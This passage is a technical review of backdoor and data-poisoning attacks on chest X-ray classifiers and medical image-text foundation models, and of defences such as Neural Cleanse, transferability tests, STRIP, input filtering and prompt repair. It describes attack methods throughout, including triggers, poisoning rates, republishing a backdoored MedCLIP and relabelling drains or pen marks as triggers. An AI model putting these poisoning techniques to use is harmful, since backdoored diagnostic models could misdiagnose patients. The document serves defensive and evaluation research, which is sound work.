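Many chest X-ray experiments use only two classes, such as "normal" and "pneumonia". Suppose the reconstructed triggers cover 20 pixels for "normal" and 100 for "pneumonia". Both sizes are 40 away from the median of 60, so the MAD is 40 and the index is 40 / (1.4826 × 40), or 0.67. Sizes of 1 and 1,000 give the same index. Qiu and colleagues proved that any two different sizes do, because both are always equally far from their median. Neural Cleanse will therefore pass every two-class model, however obvious its backdoor.

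The method works barely better with three classes, as in COVID-Net. By the same formula, trigger sizes of 20, 60 and 100 give an index of 0.67, although one trigger is far smaller than the others. Three similar sizes, 90, 100 and 101, give 6.7. The index depends mostly on how close the two larger sizes are.

Xiang and colleagues avoid comparing labels. They ask instead whether a change that fools the classifier on one image also fools it on others. To check whether "normal" is a target label, the defender takes a set of clean pneumonia radiographs and follows these steps:

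1. For one radiograph, find the smallest change that makes the classifier answer "normal".
2. Apply this change to each of the other pneumonia radiographs, and note which of them also become "normal".
3. Repeat the search from new random starting points, adding any newly affected radiographs to the list, until four searches in a row add none.
4. Calculate the share of the other radiographs on the list. Do the same for every radiograph and average the shares.

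This average is the expected transferability (ET). If it is above one half, "normal" is probably a backdoor target, because a trigger works on nearly all images, whereas the smallest change for a sound model is usually specific to one image. With four pneumonia radiographs, the changes might affect 3, 2, 3 and 2 of the other three in a backdoored model, which gives an ET of 10/12, or 0.83. In a sound model they might affect 0, 1, 0 and 0, which gives 1/12, or 0.08.

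The threshold of one half follows from considering two random images of the same class. Let M be the probability that each image's change works on the other, and N the probability that neither does. In the remaining cases only one of the two changes works, so these count half:

ET = M + ½(1 − M − N) = ½ + ½(M − N)

ET is therefore above one half exactly when mutual transfer is more common than no transfer. The formula is exact, but the claim that sound classifiers stay below one half is supported mainly by experiments.

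Xiang and colleagues tested the method on pairs of classes from six datasets of everyday images, digits and clothing, with 20 clean images per class. It correctly identified the targets in 136 of 145 models with faint added patterns and 103 of 105 with patches. Of 145 clean models, the search for faint patterns wrongly flagged none, but the search for patches wrongly flagged 14 (9.7%).

They did not test medical images. Chest radiographs resemble one another more than photographs do, so a change that makes a clean classifier mislabel one patient's image may do the same for many others. That would raise the ET of clean models and cause more false alarms. X-Mark's watermark also shifted the scores of an unpoisoned model, which suggests that the concern is realistic. PneumoniaMNIST would be an easy first dataset for testing it.

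### What changes with 14 separate outputs?

A classifier with 14 findings gives the outlier test more sizes to compare, but an attacker may want a finding either reported or hidden, so a defender would need two searches for each finding, or 28 in total. At nine minutes each, these would take about four hours. The defender should compare the sizes for adding findings separately from those for erasing them, since drawing a false nodule and covering up a real one are different tasks.

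Even within one group, the smallest change that produces each label may vary widely in size for a sound model. A few bright pixels might pass for a nodule, whereas an enlarged heart takes up much of the image. The smallest change that produces "pneumothorax" might look like a chest drain, which would reveal a shortcut rather than an attack. *Pick your Poison* (2023) reports a similarly misleading result on CIFAR-10, where Neural Cleanse reconstructed a nearly perfect trigger for a class that nobody had poisoned. Another reconstruction, for the class "airplane", resembled an actual airplane. A radiologist should therefore look at any reconstructed trigger before anyone accuses a supplier.

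Attacks on several findings at once are a separate problem for Neural Cleanse, which assumes that most labels are not targets. On handwritten digits, it could identify at most three targets out of ten. If one trigger erases all 14 findings, the trigger that Neural Cleanse reconstructs for erasing each finding will be small, so none will stand out. The attack by Nwadike and colleagues, which turns one finding on and the rest off, would have the same effect on 13 of the 14. A defender could also search for the smallest change that clears every finding together, but would have no comparable change to judge its size against.

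Xiang and colleagues' method suits this situation better because it judges each target separately. They also tested it on ten-class and 100-class models, nine with one, two or three backdoors and three with none. The highest ET was between 0.65 and 0.99 in the backdoored models and at most 0.27 in the clean ones. These models still gave each image a single label. For a chest X-ray classifier that can report several findings, the defender could treat each finding as its own two-class problem.

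Running the patch search separately for each of the 14 findings makes a false alarm more likely. If the search wrongly flags 9.7% of sound two-class models, and the findings behave independently, a sound classifier has a 76% chance of at least one false alarm. The findings share most of one network, so the true figure could be quite different, and anyone relying on the test would need to measure it first.

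The method also needs the right clean images. Checking for a trigger that adds a false hernia requires only hernia-free radiographs, which every hospital has, but checking for one that hides a hernia requires radiographs of real hernias. CheXpert's public validation set has fewer than 20 positive images each for pneumonia and fractures.

### Judging a model by comparison with others

Another approach is to train many models, poison some of them, and look for a measurable difference between the two groups. *Detecting Data Poisoning Attacks in Medical Imaging* (Asgar, 2025), a master's thesis from United Arab Emirates University, did this for chest X-ray models using explanation tools, which indicate what in an image influenced a model's answer. Asgar converted the tools' output into numerical features for each model. The clean and poisoned models formed visibly separate groups when plotted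 in three dimensions, and a classifier trained on the features distinguished the two groups with an AUROC of 0.86.

The attack in the thesis was label flipping, which has no trigger for Neural Cleanse to find, so explanation features may catch a kind of poisoning that Neural Cleanse cannot. But flipped labels can change how a model classifies ordinary radiographs, while a good backdoor barely affects this, so the result of 0.86 may not hold for attacks that use a trigger. Asgar leaves those attacks and tests on more datasets to future work.

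A hospital also can't decide what to do with a particular model from a detector's AUROC of 0.86 alone. Such a detector might catch 80% of poisoned models while flagging about a quarter of sound ones, but the hospital would have to know a suitable threshold in advance. Qiu and colleagues found that setting the threshold was a serious weakness of MNTD, which trains thousands of small sample models, with and without backdoors, and then a second classifier to separate them by their outputs. When they set the threshold from the training models and applied it to new ones, accuracy was between 49.8% and 52.5%.

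MNTD's scores depended on how long a model had trained. In one test, clean models trained for 100 epochs got higher suspicion scores than backdoored models trained for 50, and the AUROC fell to 0.13. A vendor's training settings are usually unknown, so such a detector could mistake an unfamiliar training method for an attack, or the reverse. The thesis result would be more convincing if it held for models from several developers.

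### Backdoors in medical foundation models

An attacker who tampers with a published medical foundation model has many potential victims. MedCLIP, a widely used foundation model for chest radiographs, has an image encoder and a text encoder, which each convert their input into a list of numbers. To classify a radiograph, MedCLIP compares the image's numbers with the numbers for each disease's description and chooses the disease with the closest match.

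MedCLIP trains on images and reports matched by label, which need not come from the same patient. An image labeled "pneumonia" can pair with any report of pneumonia in the same training batch, so a single false label creates many false pairs. Jin, Huang and colleagues (2024) exploited this in *Backdoor Attack on Unpaired Medical Image-Text Foundation Models*. Their attacker downloads MedCLIP, fine-tunes it and republishes it, so the attacker controls the training procedure as well as the data. The attacker first trains the image encoder to change its output for images containing a trigger but not for clean images, then fine-tunes the model on data in which a share of the images have triggers and false labels.

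On a collection of COVID-19 radiographs, a white patch succeeded more than 99% of the time, and the model was about 79% accurate on clean images. On the RSNA pneumonia images, a black patch succeeded only 63% of the time with one type of image encoder and 47% with another. Half the test images showed pneumonia, so a trigger with no effect would score about 50% on a perfect classifier if the count included images already in the target class. A frequency trigger succeeded at least 99% of the time on both datasets.

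According to the abstract, 0.05% mismatched data is enough for a 99% success rate. This figure is probably wrong, because the main text gives 0.5%, the conclusion gives 5%, and the appendix lists settings from 0.05 to 0.2. The published algorithm poisons an image when a random number falls below this setting, so 0.05 should mean 5%. The COVID-19 patch attack used 0.2, or 20%. This attacker is therefore not comparable to an insider who slips in a few images.

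Jin and colleagues tested defences only against that COVID-19 patch attack, using one type of encoder. Distorting the test images lowered the attack's success rate only from 99.8% to 98.1%. MNTD correctly classified 67% of models as clean or backdoored, against 50% for guessing. But its 40 test models were small classifiers built on two encoders, one clean and one backdoored, so the result is weak evidence about other attacks. PatchGuard masks suspicious parts of an image's representation and guarantees some answers against any patch up to a given size. It could guarantee only 8.5% of answers, and accuracy on clean images fell to 36.9%, so it is useless here.

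Neural Cleanse doesn't work directly on an encoder, because an encoder has no labels to search for. *BadEncoder* (2021) describes applying it to classifiers built on backdoored encoders, where the anomaly index always stayed below 2. *InverTune* (2025) adapts trigger reconstruction to models that match images with text. It first makes small changes to images that cause a wrong answer, without choosing which one. In a sound model, the wrong answers should spread fairly evenly over the labels, while in a backdoored model they concentrate on the target label. A chest X-ray model that already favours "no finding" could show the same concentration without any attack.

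### Backdoors in prompts

An attacker can also plant a backdoor without changing the foundation model's weights. In prompt learning, a developer adapts a model by training only the prompt, a short series of numbers placed before each disease name in the text encoder. In *BAPLe*, Hanif, Shamshad and colleagues (2024) showed that a service provider could return a backdoored prompt to a hospital. They trained the prompt together with a faint noise pattern that changes no pixel by more than 8 brightness levels out of 255, and also added a small patch. With 32 training images per class, the attack succeeded at least 96.5% of the time on three chest X-ray datasets.

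*BAPLe++*, a follow-up, tests whether such a backdoor still works when someone moves the prompt and noise to a different model. It covers four foundation models, two used on chest radiographs and two on tissue images, with three datasets for each pair. An attack moved from MedCLIP to BioMedCLIP, which was trained on a wide range of medical images and captions, had a success rate less than 10 percentage points below that of an attack designed for BioMedCLIP. The attack became much weaker when moved in the other direction. Between the two tissue models, the drop in success rate was similar in both directions but ranged from almost none to large, depending on the dataset.

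The transfer to BioMedCLIP may look stronger than it is. With a simple patch as the trigger, prompt backdoors succeeded 94% to 100% of the time on BioMedCLIP but 28% to 51% on MedCLIP, so BioMedCLIP seems easier to fool in general. The noise is also partly an adversarial example, like X-Mark's watermark, since the attacker optimises it against the model. Researchers would have to put the same trigger on radiographs and classify them with a clean prompt to separate these effects, but neither study gives a success rate for this control.

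Clustering may not reveal these attacks. In *BAPLe++*, the image activations of triggered images did not form a single cluster, probably because the attack also acts on the text side, through the prompt.

### Removing a backdoor without knowing it is there

A defender could skip detection and try to remove possible backdoors from every model. The simplest method is further training on clean images, but Wang, Yao and colleagues found that it barely helped against ordinary poisoning. After one pass through a tenth of the training data (all of it for one small dataset), the four backdoors with white squares still worked at least 93% of the time. COVID-Net's backdoors also survived clean retraining. Retraining worked much better when Wang's team used what they had learned about the trigger. They put the reconstructed trigger on a fifth of the retraining images and kept the correct labels, and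 the success rates fell to between 0.1% and 6.7%.

DePLe, the repair method in *BAPLe++*, needs no detection step. The defender keeps the foundation model fixed and learns a new prompt from a small clean set by minimising

C − D

where C is the classification loss on clean images and D is the average squared distance between the text encoder's outputs with the new prompt and with the suspect one. The subtraction rewards a prompt that classifies well while staying far from the suspect prompt. These are the results for the chest X-ray datasets:

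| Model and dataset | ASR before | ASR after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedCLIP, COVID-19 | 99.6% | 5.1% | 81.3% | 83.3% |
| MedCLIP, RSNA | 99.5% | 33.4% | 61.0% | 68.0% |
| MedCLIP, MIMIC-CXR | 99.1% | 19.2% | 47.2% | 50.5% |
| BioMedCLIP, COVID-19 | 100.0% | 54.4% | 84.1% | 83.4% |
| BioMedCLIP, RSNA | 99.9% | 30.8% | 63.6% | 57.7% |
| BioMedCLIP, MIMIC-CXR | 99.6% | 42.5% | 36.8% | 35.9% |

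In all six cases, DePLe lowered the attack's success rate more than blurring or compressing the images did. Some of the remaining "successes" are ordinary mistakes, especially on MIMIC-CXR, where accuracy is poor even though the test used only images with a single label. Such mistakes are unlikely to explain the 54.4% success rate for BioMedCLIP on COVID-19 images, since the repaired model classifies 83.4% of clean images correctly. The noise probably still affects the image encoder, which a new prompt cannot change.

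A defender who has clean labeled images could discard the suspect prompt and learn a new one in the ordinary way, so DePLe is worth using only if it works better. *BAPLe++* reports that leaving out the distance term removed the gain in clean accuracy seen in several tests, but it does not give the attack's success rate for this comparison. All the prompts in the tests had backdoors before repair, whereas most prompts that a hospital treated as a precaution would not.

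If a hospital treats a model without knowing whether it has a backdoor, a missed detection does no harm. False alarms also do little harm. When Wang, Yao and colleagues "repaired" labels that Neural Cleanse had wrongly flagged, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. But the hospital doesn't learn whether an attack took place, so it can't warn other customers or question the supplier. It also has no trigger to test the repaired model with.

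Even with a reconstructed trigger, such a test can be falsely reassuring. Wang, Yao and colleagues switched off 30% of the neurons in one layer of a face recognition model, starting with those that responded most to the reconstructed trigger. That trigger's success rate fell to 10.1%, but the attacker's original trigger still worked 87.3% of the time.

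## Can a triggered image be recognised, and told apart from an ordinary artefact?

If a backdoor survives checks and repairs of the model, a defender can still examine each incoming radiograph for a trigger. The defender can look for the part of the image that produced the classifier's prediction, or change the image and see how the prediction changes. Both methods also pick up chest drains, side markers and other ordinary features that classifiers use as shortcuts.

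### Mapping what drives a prediction

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) produces a heat map of the regions that raise the score for a finding. It combines the filter maps from one convolutional layer:

M = max(0, Σₖ wₖAₖ)

Aₖ is the map from filter k. The weight wₖ is the average gradient for that map. It measures how much the finding's raw score would rise if the map's values rose slightly. Suppose one filter has a value of 3 at the edge of a lung and a weight of 0.2, and another has a value of 4 at a trigger and a weight of 0.9. The heat map shows 0.6 at the lung edge and 3.6 at the trigger.

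Nwadike and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to their backdoored DenseNet-121. For a clean radiograph, the heat map from the last convolutional layer was centred on the lungs. When they added the trigger to the same radiograph, the hot region moved toward the breastbone, where the trigger was. The heat map from a middle layer, the 207th of 287, followed the trigger more closely. They chose this layer because its maps have the same dimensions as those of the last one, so a finer grid does not explain the improvement. They attribute it to the trigger being a few black pixels, a simple feature that earlier layers represent better.

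This evidence comes from one example image at three points in training, and Nwadike and colleagues give no detection rate. They could also compare the map with one from the same radiograph without a trigger. A hospital would have only the triggered version, so a radiologist would have to notice that the highlighted region makes no sense for the reported finding. That might be easy if the classifier reported fluid at the base of a lung, but the same map would look reasonable for an enlarged heart, because the heart lies behind the breastbone. Nwadike and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study triggers placed where a doctor would expect to see the disease.

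*Evaluating Binary, Perlin Noise, and Physical Mark Backdoor Attacks* (Nikulins, Poļaka and Sudars, 2026) compared three explanation methods on brain scans and skin photographs. Plain saliency measures how strongly the classifier's score depends on each pixel. Input×Gradient multiplies that value by the pixel's brightness, and Guided Grad-CAM combines Grad-CAM with a pixel-level map. Each attack poisoned about 10% of the images.

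| Trigger | Images | Attack success rate | Did the maps reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black background pixels changed from 0 to 1 | Brain scans | 100% | Only plain saliency did |
| Warp based on a noise pattern | Brain scans | 96% | Unclear, with unstable results |
| Pen marks | Skin photographs | 96% | All three methods did |

Input×Gradient probably missed the background trigger because it multiplies the gradient by pixel brightness, which is close to zero for a pixel with a value of 1 out of 255. Plain saliency also highlighted the background in a scan that had a real tumour and no trigger. The backdoor seemed to make the network sensitive to the background even when the trigger was absent, so a defender might notice it without having a triggered image.

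The evidence for these maps again consists mostly of a few examples. Nikulins and colleagues also tested the maps on 25 images per attack by deleting pixels in order of their supposed importance and tracking the network's confidence. For the pen marks, they replaced deleted pixels with white, but the network classified a completely white image as malignant with 100% confidence, which makes that result hard to interpret. They did not test chest radiographs, though these often have black borders that could hold the same kind of background trigger. Attackers can also make explanations misleading, as Baniecki and Biecek (2025) demonstrate in *Birds look like cars*.

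### Blending the image with others

A trigger that works on any patient's radiograph should still work when someone blends that radiograph with another. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, turned this idea into a detector that needs only the classifier's probabilities and some clean images:

1. Blend the incoming image with N randomly chosen clean images, one at a time. Gao and colleagues mostly use N = 100.
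2. Classify each blend and calculate the entropy of the probabilities, which is high when the classifier is undecided and zero when it is certain.
3. Average the entropies, and flag the incoming image if the average is below a threshold.

The average is

H = −(1/N) Σₙ Σᵢ yₙᵢ log₂ yₙᵢ

where yₙᵢ is the probability of class i for blend n. Suppose a classifier has two classes, and three blends of a clean radiograph get pneumonia probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2. The entropies are 0.47, 1.00 and 0.72, so H is 0.73. If a trigger for "normal" keeps the probabilities at 0.02, 0.01 and 0.03, H is only 0.14.

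The defender sets the threshold by calculating H for many clean images and choosing an acceptable false-positive rate. On CIFAR-10 with one of the triggers, clean images had an average H of 0.97 and a standard deviation of 0.30. If the values are normally distributed, a 1% false-positive rate puts the threshold at 0.97 − 2.33 × 0.30, or about 0.27.

Gao and colleagues tested STRIP on digits, everyday photographs and traffic signs, none larger than 32 × 32 pixels. With the threshold set for 1% false positives, STRIP missed 1.85% of digits with a small square as the trigger and no triggered images in the other four tests. It also detected a faint cartoon covering the whole picture, a kind of trigger that Neural Cleanse can miss because the trigger is so large. Ten blends per image were enough for traffic signs and added about 6 milliseconds, so speed would not be an obstacle in a hospital.

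Gao and colleagues expect the blends of a clean image to get many different labels, but H measures the classifier's uncertainty about each blend, not disagreement between blends. If half the blends get a pneumonia probability of 0.99 and the other half 0.01, the labels vary as much as they can, but H is only 0.08. A classifier that is overconfident about blends could therefore cause false alarms.

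Chest radiographs may cause further problems, though Gao and colleagues did not test any. A blend of two chest radiographs still looks like a chest, so it is less confusing than a blend of a ship and a cat. If most of the clean images are normal, the classifier may confidently label every blend of a normal radiograph as normal. With a multi-label classifier, the defender would have to calculate entropy separately for each finding. As with RPP, a plainly absent finding would look as stable as one that a trigger had erased.

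STRIP also assumes that the trigger works on every kind of image. In one test, Gao and colleagues planted a backdoor that worked on seven of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and was much weaker on the others. Triggered images still tended to have lower entropy than clean ones, but a defender without examples of triggered images could not have set a reliable threshold. A backdoor that affects only one group of patients might also escape detection, because blending in other patients' radiographs would weaken it.

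### Blurring, compressing and shifting the image

Another option is to filter every radiograph before classification to try to destroy any trigger. *BAPLe++* compares four filters on medical foundation models with a backdoored prompt. A Gaussian blur averages neighbouring pixels, JPEG compression discards fine detail, a median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, and pixel deflection replaces random pixels with nearby ones. The table gives averages over the three chest X-ray datasets.

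| Filter | ASR, MedCLIP | Clean accuracy, MedCLIP | ASR, BioMedCLIP | Clean accuracy, BioMedCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 63.2% | 99.8% | 61.5% |
| Gaussian blur | 55.8% | 63.0% | 82.3% | 59.1% |
| JPEG compression | 50.5% | 61.5% | 83.8% | 54.7% |
| Median filter | 58.9% | 61.8% | 96.7% | 61.6% |
| Pixel deflection | 47.7% | 44.3% | 54.0% | 37.4% |

Blurring barely reduced MedCLIP's accuracy, but more than half of the attacks still succeeded. Pixel deflection stopped the most attacks, but it also made both models misclassify most clean radiographs, so some of the remaining cases counted as successful attacks must be ordinary mistakes.

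The filters were much less effective on BioMedCLIP. A likely reason is that a filter can remove the trigger's faint noise but leaves most of its 24 × 24 pixel patch. The patch alone causes misclassifications far more often in BioMedCLIP than in MedCLIP.

ShrinkPad shrinks and pads the image to move the trigger and alter its pixels, but it stopped only some of the attacks in *Poisoned Lung*. An attacker can prepare for such changes. Nwadike and colleagues' backdoor still worked when the square was in a random place on each image. Kulkarni and colleagues penalised fine detail when they designed the X-Mark watermark, so that resizing would not remove it.

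A hospital can also use a filter as a detector by comparing the classifier's predictions before and after filtering. It would flag an image if the prediction changes, since the filter may have destroyed a trigger. STRIP instead flags an image if the prediction stays the same after blending, since a trigger should survive that. STRIP suits solid patches and the filter comparison suits faint noise, so a defender who doesn't know the trigger would need both tests and would get false alarms from both.

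### Drains, markers and scanner traces

A chest drain would probably cause such false alarms. Blending the radiograph with another leaves the drain visible, so if the classifier relies on drains to recognise a pneumothorax, its pneumothorax score may stay high in every blend. Grad-CAM would highlight the drain just as it highlights a trigger.

Evidence that classifiers rely on drains goes back to *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019), which examined a DenseNet-121 trained on ChestX-ray14. A radiologist who reviewed the classifier's mistakes noticed that many of the missed pneumothoraces had no drain, and then labelled the drains in the test images. The AUROC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. The classifier was therefore worse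 at recognising untreated pneumothoraces, which can be fatal. About 80% of the pneumothoraces in the test set had a drain, so the overall figure mostly reflected performance on patients whom doctors had already treated.

Drains can also produce misleading results in activation clustering. When Oakden-Rayner and colleagues ran k-means on the activations of unpoisoned pneumothorax images, drains appeared in 84% of the images in one of the two groups they selected and 17% in the other.

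*Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues, 2022) found the same pattern with a DenseNet-121 trained on CheXpert. Its AUROC was 0.85 when the pneumothorax cases had drains and 0.77 when they did not. On images from the NIH, the figures were 0.81 and 0.66. The shortcut learned from Stanford's CheXpert images therefore carried over to another hospital's, which makes sense because doctors treat pneumothorax with drains in both places.

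These comparisons do not prove that the drain itself raised the score, because pneumothoraces without drains may be smaller and harder to see. The composition of the test set also matters, because none of the images without pneumothorax in the 2022 study had a drain. A classifier that recognised only drains would therefore have scored perfectly on the test with drains.

In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (August 2026) measured an AUROC of 0.840 for radiographs with drains and 0.812 for those without. This gap is much smaller than the earlier ones, but it does not show that MedCLIP relies less on drains. Within each group, either every patient had a drain or none did, so drains could not help the classifier tell patients with a pneumothorax from those without.

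Pedersen and colleagues also attached 17 probes to MedCLIP's image encoder, each a small classifier that predicts the disease from the activations at one depth. On the NIH images, the probes' confidence differed between patients with and without drains only in the later layers. For pneumothorax in PadChest, confidence rose early, which might reflect noise from different scanners. Earlier experiments with artificial shortcuts found the same pattern, with coloured squares appearing late and noise across the whole image appearing early. Depth may therefore indicate whether a feature is local or diffuse, but it may not distinguish a drain from a planted square, because both are local.

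The scanner result is weak because images from one of the two scanners also had an "R" marker in the corner, and only four of that scanner's test images showed a pneumothorax. The drain labels were also unreliable. Software had assigned them for the NIH images without pneumothorax, and when Pedersen and colleagues looked at five images, three that the software had labeled "no drain" did contain one.

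### When a shortcut outweighs the disease

In *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (September 2026), Kina and Petersen measured how badly a drain can mislead a classifier. They built a training set from CheXpert in which 75% of patients with a pneumothorax had a drain and most patients without a pneumothorax did not. They then tested the classifier on one group in which every patient had both a pneumothorax and a drain or neither, and on another in which every patient had exactly one of the two.

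| Model | AUROC, drain and disease agree | AUROC, they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 0.995 | 0.226 |
| MedSigLIP | 0.893 | 0.568 |
| MedImageInsight | 0.898 | 0.642 |

DenseNet-121's AUROC of 0.226 is far worse than guessing, because the model usually gave a higher pneumothorax score to a patient with only a drain than to one with only a pneumothorax. The two medical foundation models did better but were also clearly affected. The exact figures are uncertain because the test set had only 100 images and most of the drain labels came from another imperfect classifier.

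Kina and Petersen argue that each score combines evidence of disease with how common the disease was among training patients with, or without, a drain. They correct for the second part. If the disease had a prevalence of π in a patient's group, the score r becomes, for a common prevalence of 50%,

r′ = (r / π) / (r / π + (1 − r) / (1 − π))

Suppose π is 0.75 with a drain and 0.25 without. A healthy patient with a drain has a score of 0.80, and a patient with an undrained pneumothorax has 0.40. The correction lowers the first score to 0.57 and raises the second to 0.67, so the sick patient now ranks higher. In the experiment, Kina and Petersen fitted a more flexible correction to each group. This brought DenseNet-121's AUROC to about 0.73 in both test groups, so the network had still learned something about the disease itself.

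The correction works only if someone knows about the shortcut and can tell whether each new radiograph contains it. A hospital could do both for drains, but not for an unknown trigger. The result does suggest checking whether evidence of disease still affects the score. It may still do so when a shortcut has shifted the score, but a strong trigger overrides it.

### How a shortcut differs from a planted trigger

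| | Shortcut, such as a drain | Planted trigger, such as a small square |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Treatment, equipment or hospital routine | An attacker's change to images or labels |
| Frequency in training data | Often thousands of images | Possibly only dozens or hundreds |
| Link to the label | Partial | Nearly perfect in the standard attack |
| When someone removes it | The score shifts, by an amount that varies | The answer usually returns to what the image shows |

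According to Pedersen and colleagues' labels, 63% of the NIH test images with a pneumothorax show a drain, but so do 46% of those without a pneumothorax. A classifier that relied only on the drain would often be wrong, so training somewhat favours using evidence from the lungs as well. An attacker's square has no such counterexamples if it never occurs naturally.

An attacker can make a trigger hard to tell apart from an ordinary artefact by using something already in the images. Nikulins and colleagues took the 335 skin photographs that had pen marks and labelled them all malignant, although 294 showed benign lesions. Doctors had drawn the marks for ordinary reasons, and only the link to the label was false. An attacker could do the same with side markers or drains on radiographs. Such a trigger would look exactly like a shortcut, and it would also affect patients the attacker never intended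 to harm.

### Adding and removing the artefact

The most direct test is to edit the suspected feature and leave the rest of the radiograph alone. Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, used an image generator to add drains to radiographs or remove them, and did the same with pacemakers. The test has four steps:

1. Find out which radiographs contain the feature. A person can label them, or software can.
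2. Assemble a test set with equal numbers of patients with and without the disease, and with and without the feature.
3. Make a copy of each radiograph in which the feature is removed if it was there, or added if it was not.
4. Classify both versions and compare the scores.

The first step is harder than it sounds. *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026) describes a drain detector that found every drain in a held-out test set and classified 97.1% of the images correctly. But the test images came from NEATX, a set of labels that, according to Pedersen and colleagues, covers only patients with a pneumothorax. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well the detector works on other patients. The mistakes that Pedersen and colleagues found in a different detector were in patients without a pneumothorax.

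To check the method, Weng and colleagues trained classifiers that should rely on the shortcut to different degrees. They varied the share of diseased training images that contained the shortcut. At 50%, the shortcut had no link to the disease. The table shows how the edits changed the classifiers' average disease scores, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Disease and shortcut | Share with shortcut | After removal | After addition | Average size of change |
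|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart, pacemaker | 100% | −0.40 | +0.26 | 0.36 |
| Enlarged heart, pacemaker | 75% | −0.14 | +0.03 | 0.15 |
| Enlarged heart, pacemaker | 50% | +0.01 | +0.02 | 0.12 |
| Pneumothorax, drain | 100% | −0.04 | +0.22 | 0.13 |
| Pneumothorax, drain | 75% | −0.01 | +0.10 | 0.07 |
| Pneumothorax, drain | 50% | +0.01 | +0.02 | 0.03 |

The more strongly a shortcut was linked to disease in the training data, the more editing it changed the classifier's scores. But editing a pacemaker changed scores by 0.12 on average even when the training data gave the classifier no reason to rely on it. Those changes went in both directions and nearly cancelled out, so a tester should look at the direction as well as the size. Adding a drain also had a much larger effect than removing one. The generator may have left traces of the drains it removed, or the classifier may have used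 other signs of treatment, but the table doesn't show which. Weng and colleagues warn that the generator can change the disease along with the shortcut, because it learned from images in which the two often occur together.

A small square is easier to edit than a drain, because the tester can paste it into any radiograph. Suppose a saliency map has highlighted a white square, and a hospital wants to know whether its pneumothorax classifier reacts to it. The tester adds the square, a drain or a harmless grey square of the same size to radiographs that have none of them. In this invented example, the average pneumothorax scores are:

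| Patients | Unedited | Grey square added | Drain added | White square added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pneumothorax | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0.97 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.98 |

The grey square has almost no effect on the scores, so the classifier is not reacting to editing in general. The drain raises the scores, but patients with a pneumothorax still score 0.45 higher than patients without one. The white square almost eliminates that difference. The classifier has a rule that overrides the patient's anatomy, and the hospital should stop relying on its pneumothorax scores whether or not anyone planted that rule.

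The test cannot show whether someone planted the feature deliberately. Kina and Petersen's DenseNet-121 ranked drains above disease without any attack, so a strong natural shortcut might produce similar results. A dataset owner's watermark might too. An attacker who changed the labels on images that show drains could leave a backdoor that looks like an ordinary shortcut. The test also covers only features that someone already suspects, which may not include a faint pattern spread over the whole image.

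Evidence about intent has to come from elsewhere. If classifiers trained on several hospitals' data all react to drains, as in the 2019 and 2022 studies, medical practice is the likely cause. It is a less likely explanation when one supplier's model reacts to one particular square. Even then, the cause could be innocent. Software that removes patients' names from radiographs may cover them with black boxes, and a classifier could learn to associate those boxes with a hospital that treats sicker patients.

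## What checks can developers, hospitals and regulators apply?

Testing a finished classifier can show that a white square has too much influence on its output, but not who put the square in the training images. Records from before training can help identify who did, so an audit starts with the files, then covers the images and the model, and continues while the model is in use. A developer can do all of this, but a hospital that buys a finished product usually has to start with the model and ask the supplier for evidence of the earlier steps.

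### Before training

Developers can first record where each image and label came from, who has changed them, and a checksum for each file. In its *Health Industry AI Cyber Governance Framework Implementation Guide* (2026), the Health Sector Coordinating Council, a coalition of US healthcare organisations that advises the government, advises organisations to trace data from the original source to the model's output, check hashes (checksums) and digital signatures before putting a model into use, and keep the training data and every deployed version of the model. If someone later finds a poisoned image, such records can show who supplied it and what else came from the same person.

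Checksums would expose an altered copy of ChestX-ray14, but not an image that an insider poisoned before it entered the hospital's archive. The case for using them comes from how checksums work rather than from experiments with poisoned radiographs.

The developer then reserves a clean set of images before anyone trains on the data. Several radiologists should label these images without seeing the existing labels, and the people who manage the training set should not be able to edit the clean set. RPP, Neural Cleanse and the transferability test all need trusted images, as does any reliable count of missed cases.

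Selecting images for a clean set at random does not work for rare findings, because 1,000 random images from ChestX-ray14 would include only about two that show a hernia. Even 20 hernia images allow only a rough estimate of the classifier's miss rate. If it misses four of them, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 44%. A clean set also gives no protection if the attacker can tamper with it.

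### Screening the images

Next, the developer trains a temporary model on the suspect data and screens the images of each finding separately. The best evidence for this step comes from Tamang, whose clustering program found nearly all the poisoned images in a set of very small, single-label chest radiographs. The screening may miss clean-label poisoning, erased labels and attacks on a very common label.

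Abtahi and colleagues list spectral signatures, together with input validation, as the primary defence in their pneumonia scenario, where an insider poisons about 250 of a million images. But if half of the million images are labelled "no pneumonia", the poisoned images make up only 0.05% of that class, and the average poisoned image would have to be roughly 45 standard deviations from the average clean one to stand out.

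False alarms are the other difficulty. Suppose an attacker has poisoned 500 of the 112,120 images in ChestX-ray14, and a detector flags 90% of the poisoned images and 10% of the clean ones. These rates are slightly better than those *RPP* reports for naturally imbalanced wildlife photographs. The detector would flag 450 poisoned images and 11,162 clean ones, so only 3.9% of its flags would be correct. For half of them to be correct, it would have to flag only 0.4% of the clean images while still catching 90% of the poisoned ones.

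### Why automatic deletion is risky

Deleting every flagged image would remove a tenth of the clean data. If the false alarms were spread evenly, the hernia class would lose about 23 of its 227 images. But a detector could flag all 227 and add only 0.2 percentage points to its overall false positive rate. The developer might then train the next classifier without any hernia images and not notice.

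If the attacker targeted hernia, 727 images would have that label, including the poisoned ones. Deleting images at the same rates would leave 50 poisoned images and about 204 real ones. Fifty might still be enough for a backdoor, since Tamang planted one with about 47, although in a much smaller dataset.

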